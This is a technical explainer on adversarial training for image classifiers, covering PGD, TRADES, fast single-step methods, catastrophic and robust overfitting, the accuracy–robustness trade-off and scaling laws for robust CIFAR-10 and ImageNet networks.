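For example, the random start might move a pixel value of 100, on the 0–255 scale, to 103. While the gradient stays positive, the next steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection pulls 109 back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the value moves to 106. Ten steps of 2 cover a distance of 20, and the allowed range is only 16 wide, so every value can reach either end from any starting point. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that training with attacks of fewer than seven steps often produced networks with misleading gradients, and that using more than ten steps brought no significant gain.

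The update in step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, even though it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tests whether projected gradient descent (PGD) finds perturbations with close to the maximum loss. For several images, the paper restarts PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed region. The resulting perturbations were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The paper therefore conjectures that other gradient-based attacks would not find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does. The experiment can't rule out rare perturbations with much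 higher loss, but it suggests that random restarts are a poor way to find them.

Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven steps instead of ten, was 87.3% accurate on clean images, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. On MNIST, with a much larger budget of 0.3, their network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under their strongest attack. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Six years later, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reported 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the help of synthetic training images.

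### The inner maximum in a linear model

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula, which gives some idea of what adversarial training does to the weights. Let y be +1 for "cat" and −1 for "truck", and let the loss be the usual logistic one, log(1 + e^(−y·s(x))), where s(x) is the score. This loss only ever rises as y·s(x) falls, and the most that an attacker can lower y·s(x) is ε Σ|wᵢ|, as in the earlier linear example. The worst-case loss is therefore

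$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-y\,s(x) + \epsilon \textstyle\sum_i |w_i|\big)\Big).$$

Adversarial training of a linear model is thus ordinary training with ε Σ|wᵢ| subtracted from every margin. The "cat" image from that example has a score of 0.5 and an ordinary loss of 0.47. With ε = 8/255, the subtracted term is 0.96, which raises the loss to 0.95.

The trainer can reduce this loss by shrinking the sum of absolute weights, but that also shrinks the score. Roughly, a weight is worth keeping only if, per unit of weight, its input adds more to the average margin than the ε the attacker can remove. A pixel that differs only slightly between cats and trucks fails this test, however reliable the difference is, so its weight goes to zero. Thousands of such pixels together can classify clean images very well, which is one reason to expect some loss of clean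 accuracy.

The effect resembles an ordinary penalty on the sum of absolute weights, a common way to keep models simple. But here the penalty is inside the loss, so it shrinks for images that the model already classifies with a large margin. In a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of the weights, which helps explain why directly penalising large gradients recovers much of the benefit of adversarial training.

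### TRADES and its β

The most common alternative objective is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived from a simple decomposition. A model fails on an image under attack either because it misclassifies the image to begin with, or because it classifies the image correctly but the boundary lies within ε. The robust error is the sum of these two shares, the natural error and the boundary error. TRADES gives each its own term:

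$$J(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x+\delta),\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the other term, D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ, and PGD looks for the perturbation that changes the model's output most. The correct label y does not appear there, so the term rewards a stable answer whether or not the answer is right. (The clean image gives a divergence of exactly zero and a zero gradient, so the attack has to begin from a tiny random shift.)

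The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the trainer will give up for stability. Zhang and colleagues, who write it as 1/λ, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD. Some of their results:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
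| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Early gains in robustness require a smaller loss of clean accuracy per point than later ones. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2 points. Going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 2.1 points and raises accuracy under attack by less than one. On MNIST, going from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the tradeoff depends heavily on the task.

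Gowal and colleagues compared TRADES with plain adversarial training on WideResNet-28-10, using a stronger set of attacks. Plain training gave 84.85% clean and 50.80% robust accuracy, and TRADES gave 82.74% and 51.91%. When they raised the plain training budget from 8/255 to 9.6/255 and still tested at 8/255, plain training gave 83.60% and 51.81%. This achieved nearly all of the gain in robustness with a smaller loss of clean accuracy, so for this network TRADES was mostly a convenient way to choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy.

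### The rest of the recipe

Of the other ingredients in common use, weight averaging has the best evidence. After every update, the trainer also updates a second copy of the weights, θ′, which follows the first slowly:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta .$$

The averaged copy plays no part in training, but it becomes the final model. With τ = 0.995, it mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. Gowal and colleagues found that averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points when training on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.73 points with added unlabelled images. Averaging also made the choice of when to stop training less important. Robust accuracy on new images often peaks and then declines (robust overfitting), but the averaged model stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, or passes through the training set.

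The evidence for smooth activation functions is more mixed. Most networks use ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and therefore has a kink at zero. Replacing it with SiLU, which has a similar shape but no kink, added 0.80 points without extra images and 1.13 with them. Other smooth functions did not reliably help, and their ranking changed when extra images were added, so smoothness alone probably does not explain SiLU's advantage. Activations also interact with weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports better robustness with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ than with smaller values, but for some activations that value made the model much worse.

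Label smoothing seems to add little. It lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to, say, 90%, and spreads the rest over the other classes. Gowal and colleagues tried it when training with extra images, some of which a classifier had mislabelled, and saw no improvement. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) raised the smoothing from 0.1 to 0.2. Robust accuracy rose by 0.2 points for a vision transformer and fell by 0.2 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. That test doesn't show what happens without smoothing, but it gives little reason to tune the amount.

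These gains partly add up. Using TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU together, a WideResNet-34-20 reached 56.86% robust accuracy without extra data, compared with 53.74% for the best earlier network of that size. Its clean accuracy was also half a percentage point higher.

Current methods still build on this approach. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses TRADES with ten steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, together with synthetic images from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. It adds a training term that pulls the classifier's internal features on each perturbed image towards the diffusion model's features for the same image. The paper reports gains in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The diffusion model is only needed during training, so the finished classifier runs no slower.

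Any new objective can weaken the training attack instead of strengthening the model. When Gowal and colleagues had the training attack maximise the gap between the best wrong class and the right one, the network scored 54.72% under PGD with 40 steps, slightly above the 53.87% for plain training. Under stronger attacks it scored 48.79%, two points below plain training.

### What it costs

Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass, like an ordinary training iteration. Ten attack steps and one weight update therefore take about as much compute as eleven ordinary iterations. The attack does not need the gradients of the weights, which take roughly a third of the compute in an ordinary iteration, so an efficient implementation can skip them and reduce the total to about eight. Nine times the ordinary compute is a reasonable figure for planning.

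Measured training times match the number of passes. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed adversarial training with seven attack steps on a small CIFAR-10 network at 104.94 seconds per epoch. A method that computes gradients once per iteration took 13.08 seconds. Adversarial training therefore took 8.0 times as long, as expected for seven attack steps and one weight update.

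That faster method is "free" adversarial training, which Ali Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the input. The trainer uses the first to update the weights and the second to update the perturbation, then repeats this on the same batch several times, typically eight, before moving on. With eight repeats, the trainer makes one-eighth as many passes through the data to keep the total computation the same as in ordinary training. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 85.87% clean and 46.13% robust accuracy for a WideResNet-34-10 trained this way.

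Wong and colleagues returned to an even older idea, training on the fast gradient sign method, which most researchers had dismissed as useless against PGD. They found that it works if the single step begins from a random point in the allowed region. Each epoch then takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All the runs use the same small network and the same techniques for speeding up training.

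| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free", eight repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

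They conclude that single-step training is as effective as PGD training. They are right if the comparison is with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but they also list a PGD result of their own that is 4.6 points ahead. The gap is wider on ImageNet. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) lists a ResNet-50 from fast training with 26.24% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and one from standard adversarial training with 34.96% and higher clean accuracy. Single-step training is therefore good for trying out ideas, but a doubtful choice for a final model if there is enough compute for a better method.

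### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the single-step runs in the table ended with no robustness, a failure Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Over a couple of epochs, a reasonably robust network starts to misclassify every image under PGD, including the training images, while still resisting the single-step attack it trains on.

A likely cause of the collapse is that the training attack has too little variety. A single step of 8/255 from the unaltered image changes each value by exactly 8/255 up or down, or not at all. The network can learn to handle those few changes and still misclassify images with changes in between. Consistent with this, PGD perturbations against a collapsed network tended to lie inside the allowed region, away from its edge, while those against a healthy network lay near the edge. A random start fills in the values in between, but a step of 16/255 undoes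 this because it moves every value to the edge, wherever it started. In the reported tests, every step size above 11/255 led to collapse.

Accuracy under PGD reveals the collapse, but the usual training curves do not. The loss on single-step perturbations keeps falling, and clean accuracy can even look better than before. The collapsed run with a step of 16/255 had the highest clean accuracy in the table. To detect collapse, Wong and colleagues ran a 5-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch. If accuracy drops suddenly towards zero, the network has collapsed, and the trainer should stop and go back to the last good checkpoint. This saved part of the robustness in the failed runs. The run with a step of 16/255 recovered to 40.38% under PGD, though its clean accuracy was only 70.93% because training had ended early.

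A single successful run is weak evidence that a single-step method is stable, because results can depend on the random seed. On MNIST, the authors repeated an earlier single-step method, which used a more restricted random start, with ten different seeds. Its accuracy under PGD averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the same settings sometimes worked and sometimes failed completely. Their own version averaged 86.21% with a standard deviation below one point.

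### The loss of clean accuracy

An undefended WideResNet-28-10 classifies almost 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. After plain adversarial training, the same architecture reaches 84.85% in experiments by Gowal and colleagues. Whether losing 10 points is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If all errors are equally harmful and the undefended network misclassifies every attacked input, the robust network makes fewer errors overall once about 16% of inputs are adversarial. The threshold is lower if errors under attack do more damage than ordinary ones.

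Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that some of this loss may be inherent. They constructed a task with two classes, +1 and −1, in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is tiny.

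Each weak feature is barely correlated with the class, but their average predicts it well. With 10,000 of them and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct class 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature's mean from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature has a value of ±1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

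No classifier can have the best of both here, for the following reason. Consider an input of class +1 whose strong feature is right and whose weak features the attacker has shifted. It looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Any classifier must treat the two alike, so every correct answer on one is an error on the other. The unaltered inputs with a wrong strong feature are 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore get at most a fifth of them wrong, and so it gets at most a fifth of the attacked inputs of the other kind right. Those inputs are 95% of the data under attack, which caps robust accuracy at 19%. In general, with a clean error rate of δ and a strong feature that is right with probability p, robust accuracy is at most

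$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. Adversarial training of a linear classifier produces the latter, whereas ordinary training produces a classifier with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. More data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the task.

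The proof is sound, but it applies to images only if they resemble the constructed task. In that task, the attacker can change the input enough to make all the weak features indicate the wrong class, and the strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. People lose little or no accuracy when someone changes an image by 8/255, which suggests that strong features are enough to identify most objects in photographs. Tsipras and colleagues accept that an accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given benchmark, but argue that networks may still get their last few points of accuracy from weak features and would lose those points in robust training. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many.

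There is strong evidence that better data reduces the loss of clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10, labelled by an ordinary classifier, and repeated plain adversarial training with the same architecture. Clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.93% and robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%. Both could not have risen if the trade-off were fixed, so much of the original loss came from having too few images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also uses an ordinary network to label extra images, then uses TRADES to keep the new network's answers stable on them.

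Better objectives have produced smaller gains. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that a network classifies correctly but that a perturbation of only 0.8/255 can make it misclassify. Changing the strength of the training perturbation on these images hardly affected final robustness, although it did affect clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on the remaining images badly damaged robustness. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses smaller perturbations on the first group, which lies close to the decision boundary. It also blends the perturbed versions of two random crops or flips of an image, and trains the network's answer for the blend to match its answers for the two unperturbed versions, mixed in the same proportions.

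The Generalist method of Wang, Mo and colleagues trains two copies of a network, one on clean images and the other on perturbed ones, each with its own settings. Throughout training, a third copy holds the average of their weights. Late in training, it periodically replaces both copies to keep them from diverging. This third copy is the final model, and it is no larger than an ordinary network. The table shows results for both methods on CIFAR-10 without extra data.

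| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, plain adversarial training | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 85.35% | 51.88% |
| WideResNet-28-10, RAAT | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| WideResNet-32-10, plain adversarial training | 87.32% | 46.11% |
| WideResNet-32-10, Generalist | 91.03% | 52.91% |

RAAT matches the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training and comes within about 0.1 points of the robustness of TRADES, which is a real but small improvement on either method. Generalist gains 3.7 points of clean accuracy and 6.8 points of robust accuracy over its own baseline, which is weak. Plain adversarial training of a slightly smaller network in the RAAT study is almost 5 points more robust than that baseline, which leaves Generalist a gain in robustness of about 2 points. Some of this could come from weight averaging, which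 is built into Generalist and also helps plain adversarial training. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, Generalist improved clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and robust accuracy from 34.96% to 35.88%.

The gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence that some of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. But 91% is still about 4 points below an undefended network, and a trainer who has chosen a method and a dataset still has to trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy. A variant of RAAT with a different loss function raised robust accuracy on WideResNet-28-10 from 51.76% to 52.10% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.54% to 82.80%.

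## How to divide a budget between model size, architecture and data

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks of recent years are trained in much the same way, with TRADES, ten attack steps and weight averaging. They differ mainly in the size of the network and the number of images. With a fixed amount of computing power, increasing one means reducing the other, because each attack step takes more computation on a larger network and each extra image needs its own attack. There are theoretical reasons to increase both, but the best balance between them has to be found by experiment.

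### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that training a robust classifier can take far more examples than training an accurate one. Their main model has two classes, +1 and −1, and inputs with d values. Each value is the class label times a fixed number of typical size 1, plus bell-curve noise whose standard deviation grows with d^(1/4). The class is hard to tell from any single value but can be identified from all of them together.

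With d = 3,072 and a noise level of 4.5, the simplest classifier, which uses one labelled example as its weight vector, gets fewer than 1% of clean inputs wrong. Yet an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 defeats it about 99% of the time. Most of each weight is noise from the one training example. On a clean input, the noisy parts of the weights mostly cancel, but an attacker can exploit them by pushing every input value against its weight. Averaging ten examples cuts the noise in the weights by a factor of about three, and the error under attack falls to about 2%.

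In this model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows as ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor, while one example is enough for clean accuracy. With fewer examples than robustness requires, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Going from a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, to an ImageNet image, with 150,528, would require seven times as many examples at the same ε.

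The result depends heavily on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 before classifying removes the attacker's changes, and one example is again enough. MNIST digits are almost black and white, which probably explains why robustness was so much easier to achieve on them. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network that resisted attack on nearly all its training images but only 47% of test images. It classified about 87% of unperturbed test images correctly, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness.

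### Why it may need more parameters

A second theorem concerns the size of the model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the ℓ2 length of the input change that causes it. A small constant means that no short perturbation can move the output far. For n training examples with d values each and a model with p parameters, any function that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow has

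$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a term for how closely it fits. Fitting n examples at all takes roughly n parameters, while fitting them smoothly takes roughly n × d.

The proof is based on counting the functions a model can represent. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost every input, which is related to the concentration of measure behind the impossibility theorems. To match random labels of +1 and −1, such a function would have to take unusual values at a large share of the training points. If its Lipschitz constant is Λ, the chance that it does so is at most about e^(−nd/Λ²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/Λ².

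For CIFAR-10, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters. This is a poor target because the theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters but reached only 57.14% robust accuracy when Gowal and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 alone.

The right value of d is also unclear. Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant value to be an effective dimension well below the number of pixels. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images of one CIFAR-10 class have between 10 and 24 effective dimensions, which would lower the requirement to about a million parameters, fewer than any serious network has. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke assumed 15 to 150 dimensions and predicted a requirement of 1–10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up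 to about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke suggested 10–100 billion parameters, at a time when robust networks had at most a billion. They called this comparison highly speculative.

The theorem differs from practice in other ways. It uses ℓ2 distance and assumes noisy labels, and it limits how smooth a model that fits its training set can be, rather than how accurate the model is under attack on new images. This last difference matters most for a budget. Training on 50 million synthetic images raises n × d to 150 billion, yet it makes networks with a thousandth as many parameters more robust. These networks no longer fit their training set closely, so the theorem's condition fails and its bound does not apply to them.

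Later work has changed the assumptions more than the practical advice. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the bound to distributions with heavier tails, under an extra condition on the model's capacity. For arbitrary bounded data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a bound of only √(n/p), without the factor d, which would require just 50,000 parameters on CIFAR-10. It also proves a bound of order n^(1/d) for models of any size, which *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects to the gap between training and test loss under attack. On CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.004, so this bound excludes almost nothing at the dimension of real images.

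### Robust overfitting and synthetic images

Too few training examples cause robust overfitting, in which accuracy on perturbed test images falls as adversarial training continues. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) used standard adversarial training on a CIFAR-10 network and tested it with PGD throughout. Its robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, even though the loss on perturbed training images kept improving. On ImageNet, further training reduced robust accuracy from 37.3% to an average of 14.5%. Robust overfitting is slower than the catastrophic overfitting of single-step methods, and it also affects PGD training and TRADES.

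The simplest remedy for overfitting is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them, and kept the best checkpoint. Its robust accuracy on the test set was within 0.2 points of the best checkpoint's. In a separate comparison, they chose the checkpoint from plain adversarial training that did best on the test set itself. It scored 57.7% against the attack for which TRADES had reported 56.6%. The TRADES result also came from an early checkpoint, so its apparent advantage over plain adversarial training had been largely due to when training stopped. Penalties on the weights and two popular forms of image augmentation did no better than early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier did better, raising a ResNet-18 from about 53% to 59.8%. Larger networks also overfitted, but their best checkpoints were better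 than those of smaller networks.

Researchers still debate the cause. One plausible explanation is that a network trained on the same 50,000 images hundreds of times can learn to resist attacks around each one individually, in ways that do not carry over to new images. Fresh training images leave less opportunity for this. Wang and colleagues, whose network trained on diffusion-generated images held the CIFAR-10 record in 2023, measured the effect by training a WideResNet-28-10 with different numbers of generated images added. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

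| Generated images | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Half a million generated images eliminate overfitting. Beyond that, the gains level off, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. The length of training is at least as good an explanation. Each of the 400 epochs used 35,000 generated images, so a run drew only 14 million and missed most of a 50-million set. Generated images are valuable partly because they make long training worthwhile. When Wang and colleagues used 20 million images with larger batches and trained for 2,400 epochs instead of 400, the same architecture improved from 63.69% to 67.31%.

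The quality of the generated images matters too. It is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of image features in a generated set with those of real images, and is zero if the statistics match. With a million images at an FID of 35.5, the network reached 57.78%. With an FID of 2.5 it reached 62.81%, and with 1.8 it reached 63.35%. An earlier study needed 100 million images from an older generator, with an FID of about 3.3, to reach 63.38% on the same architecture.

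### A scaling law for adversarial training

The most thorough study of the trade-off is *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024). They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic CIFAR-10 images of seven quality levels, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. They used five dataset sizes between 5 and 100 million images for the best generators, and three sizes up to 30 million for the others. Nearly every image appeared only once in a run, so that the results would reflect the value of new images rather than repeated ones. They ran more than 200 combinations, all with Wang and colleagues' TRADES recipe.

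They then fitted a formula for the test loss under attack. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and F for the FID, their main fit is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

The first term is the loss due to finite model size, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss due to finite data. The third does not depend on N or D, so scaling cannot remove it. Poor-quality images raise this third term and shrink the part of the loss that more images can reduce. The formula predicted the results for two quality levels that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit, although it was inaccurate for the worst images. A separate linear fit converts the loss L to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack: accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 L.

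Compute is the other half of the problem. They found that a training run takes about

$$C \approx 7{,}822 \times N \times D$$

arithmetic operations. For language models, the corresponding factor is about 6. Adversarial training with ten attack steps accounts for a factor of nine in the difference. The rest arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, about 145 on average here. The constant therefore holds for WideResNets on 32 × 32 images and needs measuring again for anything else.

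The best split minimises the loss for a fixed compute budget C. Model size N and dataset size D should both grow roughly as the square root of C, so four times the compute calls for a network about twice as large and about twice as many images. This holds only for good images. A simpler fit, made separately for each image generator, put the best exponent for model size at 0.56 for an FID of 1.76 and 0.73 for an FID of 35.5, where a lower FID means better images. When the extra images are poor, more of the budget should therefore go into the network.

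By this standard, Wang and colleagues' earlier record-setting network was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network less than a third of the size with the same compute. In the table, the number of images seen includes repeats, and I calculated the compute from the formula.

| Network | Parameters | Images seen | Operations | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
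|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The smaller network scored 0.9 points higher, which is well outside ordinary variation between runs. Five repeats of a smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. But the new runs also used images from three generators instead of one, and the greater variety may explain some of the gain. For the three networks in the table, the formula predicts 70.8%, 71.2% and 73.6%, very close to the measured values. The agreement is a little lucky, because the formula predicts accuracy under PGD, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack, and because these runs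 mixed some real images with the synthetic ones.

The largest network scored another 2.1 points above the middle one but needed nearly seven times the compute. Its result was the record at the time but has since been beaten. Another run used no real images and still reached 71.7%, so a good generator can almost completely replace the original training set, although the generator itself learned from real images.

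Later results are consistent with scale being one factor among several. Huang and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 67.31% to 67.86% by adding diffusion-model features to the training objective, and they also found that the amount of synthetic data mattered. By the formula, the same gain from scaling would require roughly 40% more compute. A better training signal can therefore shift the whole curve, and the fitted constants describe one training recipe and one family of networks.

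### The predicted plateau near 90%

As N and D grow without limit, only the third term of the formula remains. With perfect synthetic images (an FID of zero), this term is 0.48 and the accuracy is about 90%. With images from the best generator in the study (an FID of 1.65), it is 0.56 and the accuracy is about 84%. The widely quoted limit of 90% therefore assumes better synthetic images than any Bartoldson and colleagues had. They also fitted an alternative formula to the same experiments, which gives a limit nearer 87% with perfect images.

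Approaching the limit is impractical in any case. They estimate that human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, about 700 million times the compute of their largest run. 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do this. Extrapolations over nine orders of magnitude are unreliable, and the estimate assumes that nobody improves the training method, so it is best read as evidence that scaling up the current method will not be enough.

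One possible reason for a limit below 100% is that the attack sometimes destroys the evidence for the correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network and asked three people to classify the perturbed versions, then the originals. GPT-4 also classified the perturbed versions. They counted a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four raters got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 of the images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters chose the same wrong class as the network. For example, a perturbed image of a horse looked like a dog.

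If people would classify the other 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%. This is strikingly close to the predicted plateau, but I would not put much weight on the match. All three people were on the research team. They also made a fair number of errors on the clean versions of these difficult, tiny pictures, so not every mistake means that the attack destroyed the image. On the other hand, the attack targeted the network, and one aimed at human vision might have misled them more often.

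It is more certain that some images are invalid than exactly what share are. A budget of 8/255 therefore does not always preserve the label, contrary to the usual justification for small norm budgets. Leaving out the 727 images would raise the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, but comparing that score with other networks' would be unfair because the removed images all come from this network's own failures. A fair benchmark would have to judge validity independently of the model under test. In training, too, even the weaker ten-step attack sometimes produces an image that no longer matches its label.

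### Choosing an architecture

Within one family of convolutional networks, increasing model size improves robustness more when there is more training data. Wang and colleagues found that moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added 2.2 points of robust accuracy with a million generated images and 3.5 points with 50 million, although the larger network also trained somewhat longer in the second comparison. On CIFAR-100, the same change added 3.0 and 3.8 points, respectively.

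Redesigning the network at a similar scale has produced smaller gains. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a modified WideResNet that raised the record set by Wang and colleagues from 70.69% to 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues gained more than twice as much by moving compute from the network to the data.

Newer architectures matter more on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* found that ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, gave the best ℓ∞ robustness across a range of model sizes and amounts of compute after its first layer was replaced with a short stack of convolutions. Vision transformers split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They have fewer built-in assumptions about neighbouring pixels than convolutional networks, so they must learn more from the data. On CIFAR-10, they outperformed wide convolutional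 networks only when synthetic images were added to the training data. With 50,000 images and no generator to make more, a WideResNet is the safer choice.

Comparisons between architectures should match compute as well as parameter count, because two networks with the same number of parameters can differ several-fold in the operations they need per image.

### Scale without adversarial training

Many teams start from a large pretrained model instead of training from scratch. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 such models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Most had no adversarial training. The attacks were chosen without access to the model and made visible changes, such as colour shifts, semi-transparent masks, new backgrounds, noise, blur and artistic renderings. The results therefore concern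 general robustness and have little bearing on robust accuracy at 8/255.

Averaged over six categories of attack, the success rate in per cent fell with the number of training images x and the number of parameters N as

$$55.53 - 3.16\log_{10} x \quad\text{and}\quad 141.18 - 13.39\log_{10} N .$$

Tenfold more data thus cut attack success by about 3.2 points, and a tenfold larger model cut it by about 13.4. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images is an increase of about 18,500 times, or 4.3 factors of ten. By the first formula, this increase lowers attack success by 13.5 points, from about 36% to 23%, which is about the same reduction as a tenfold larger model gives.

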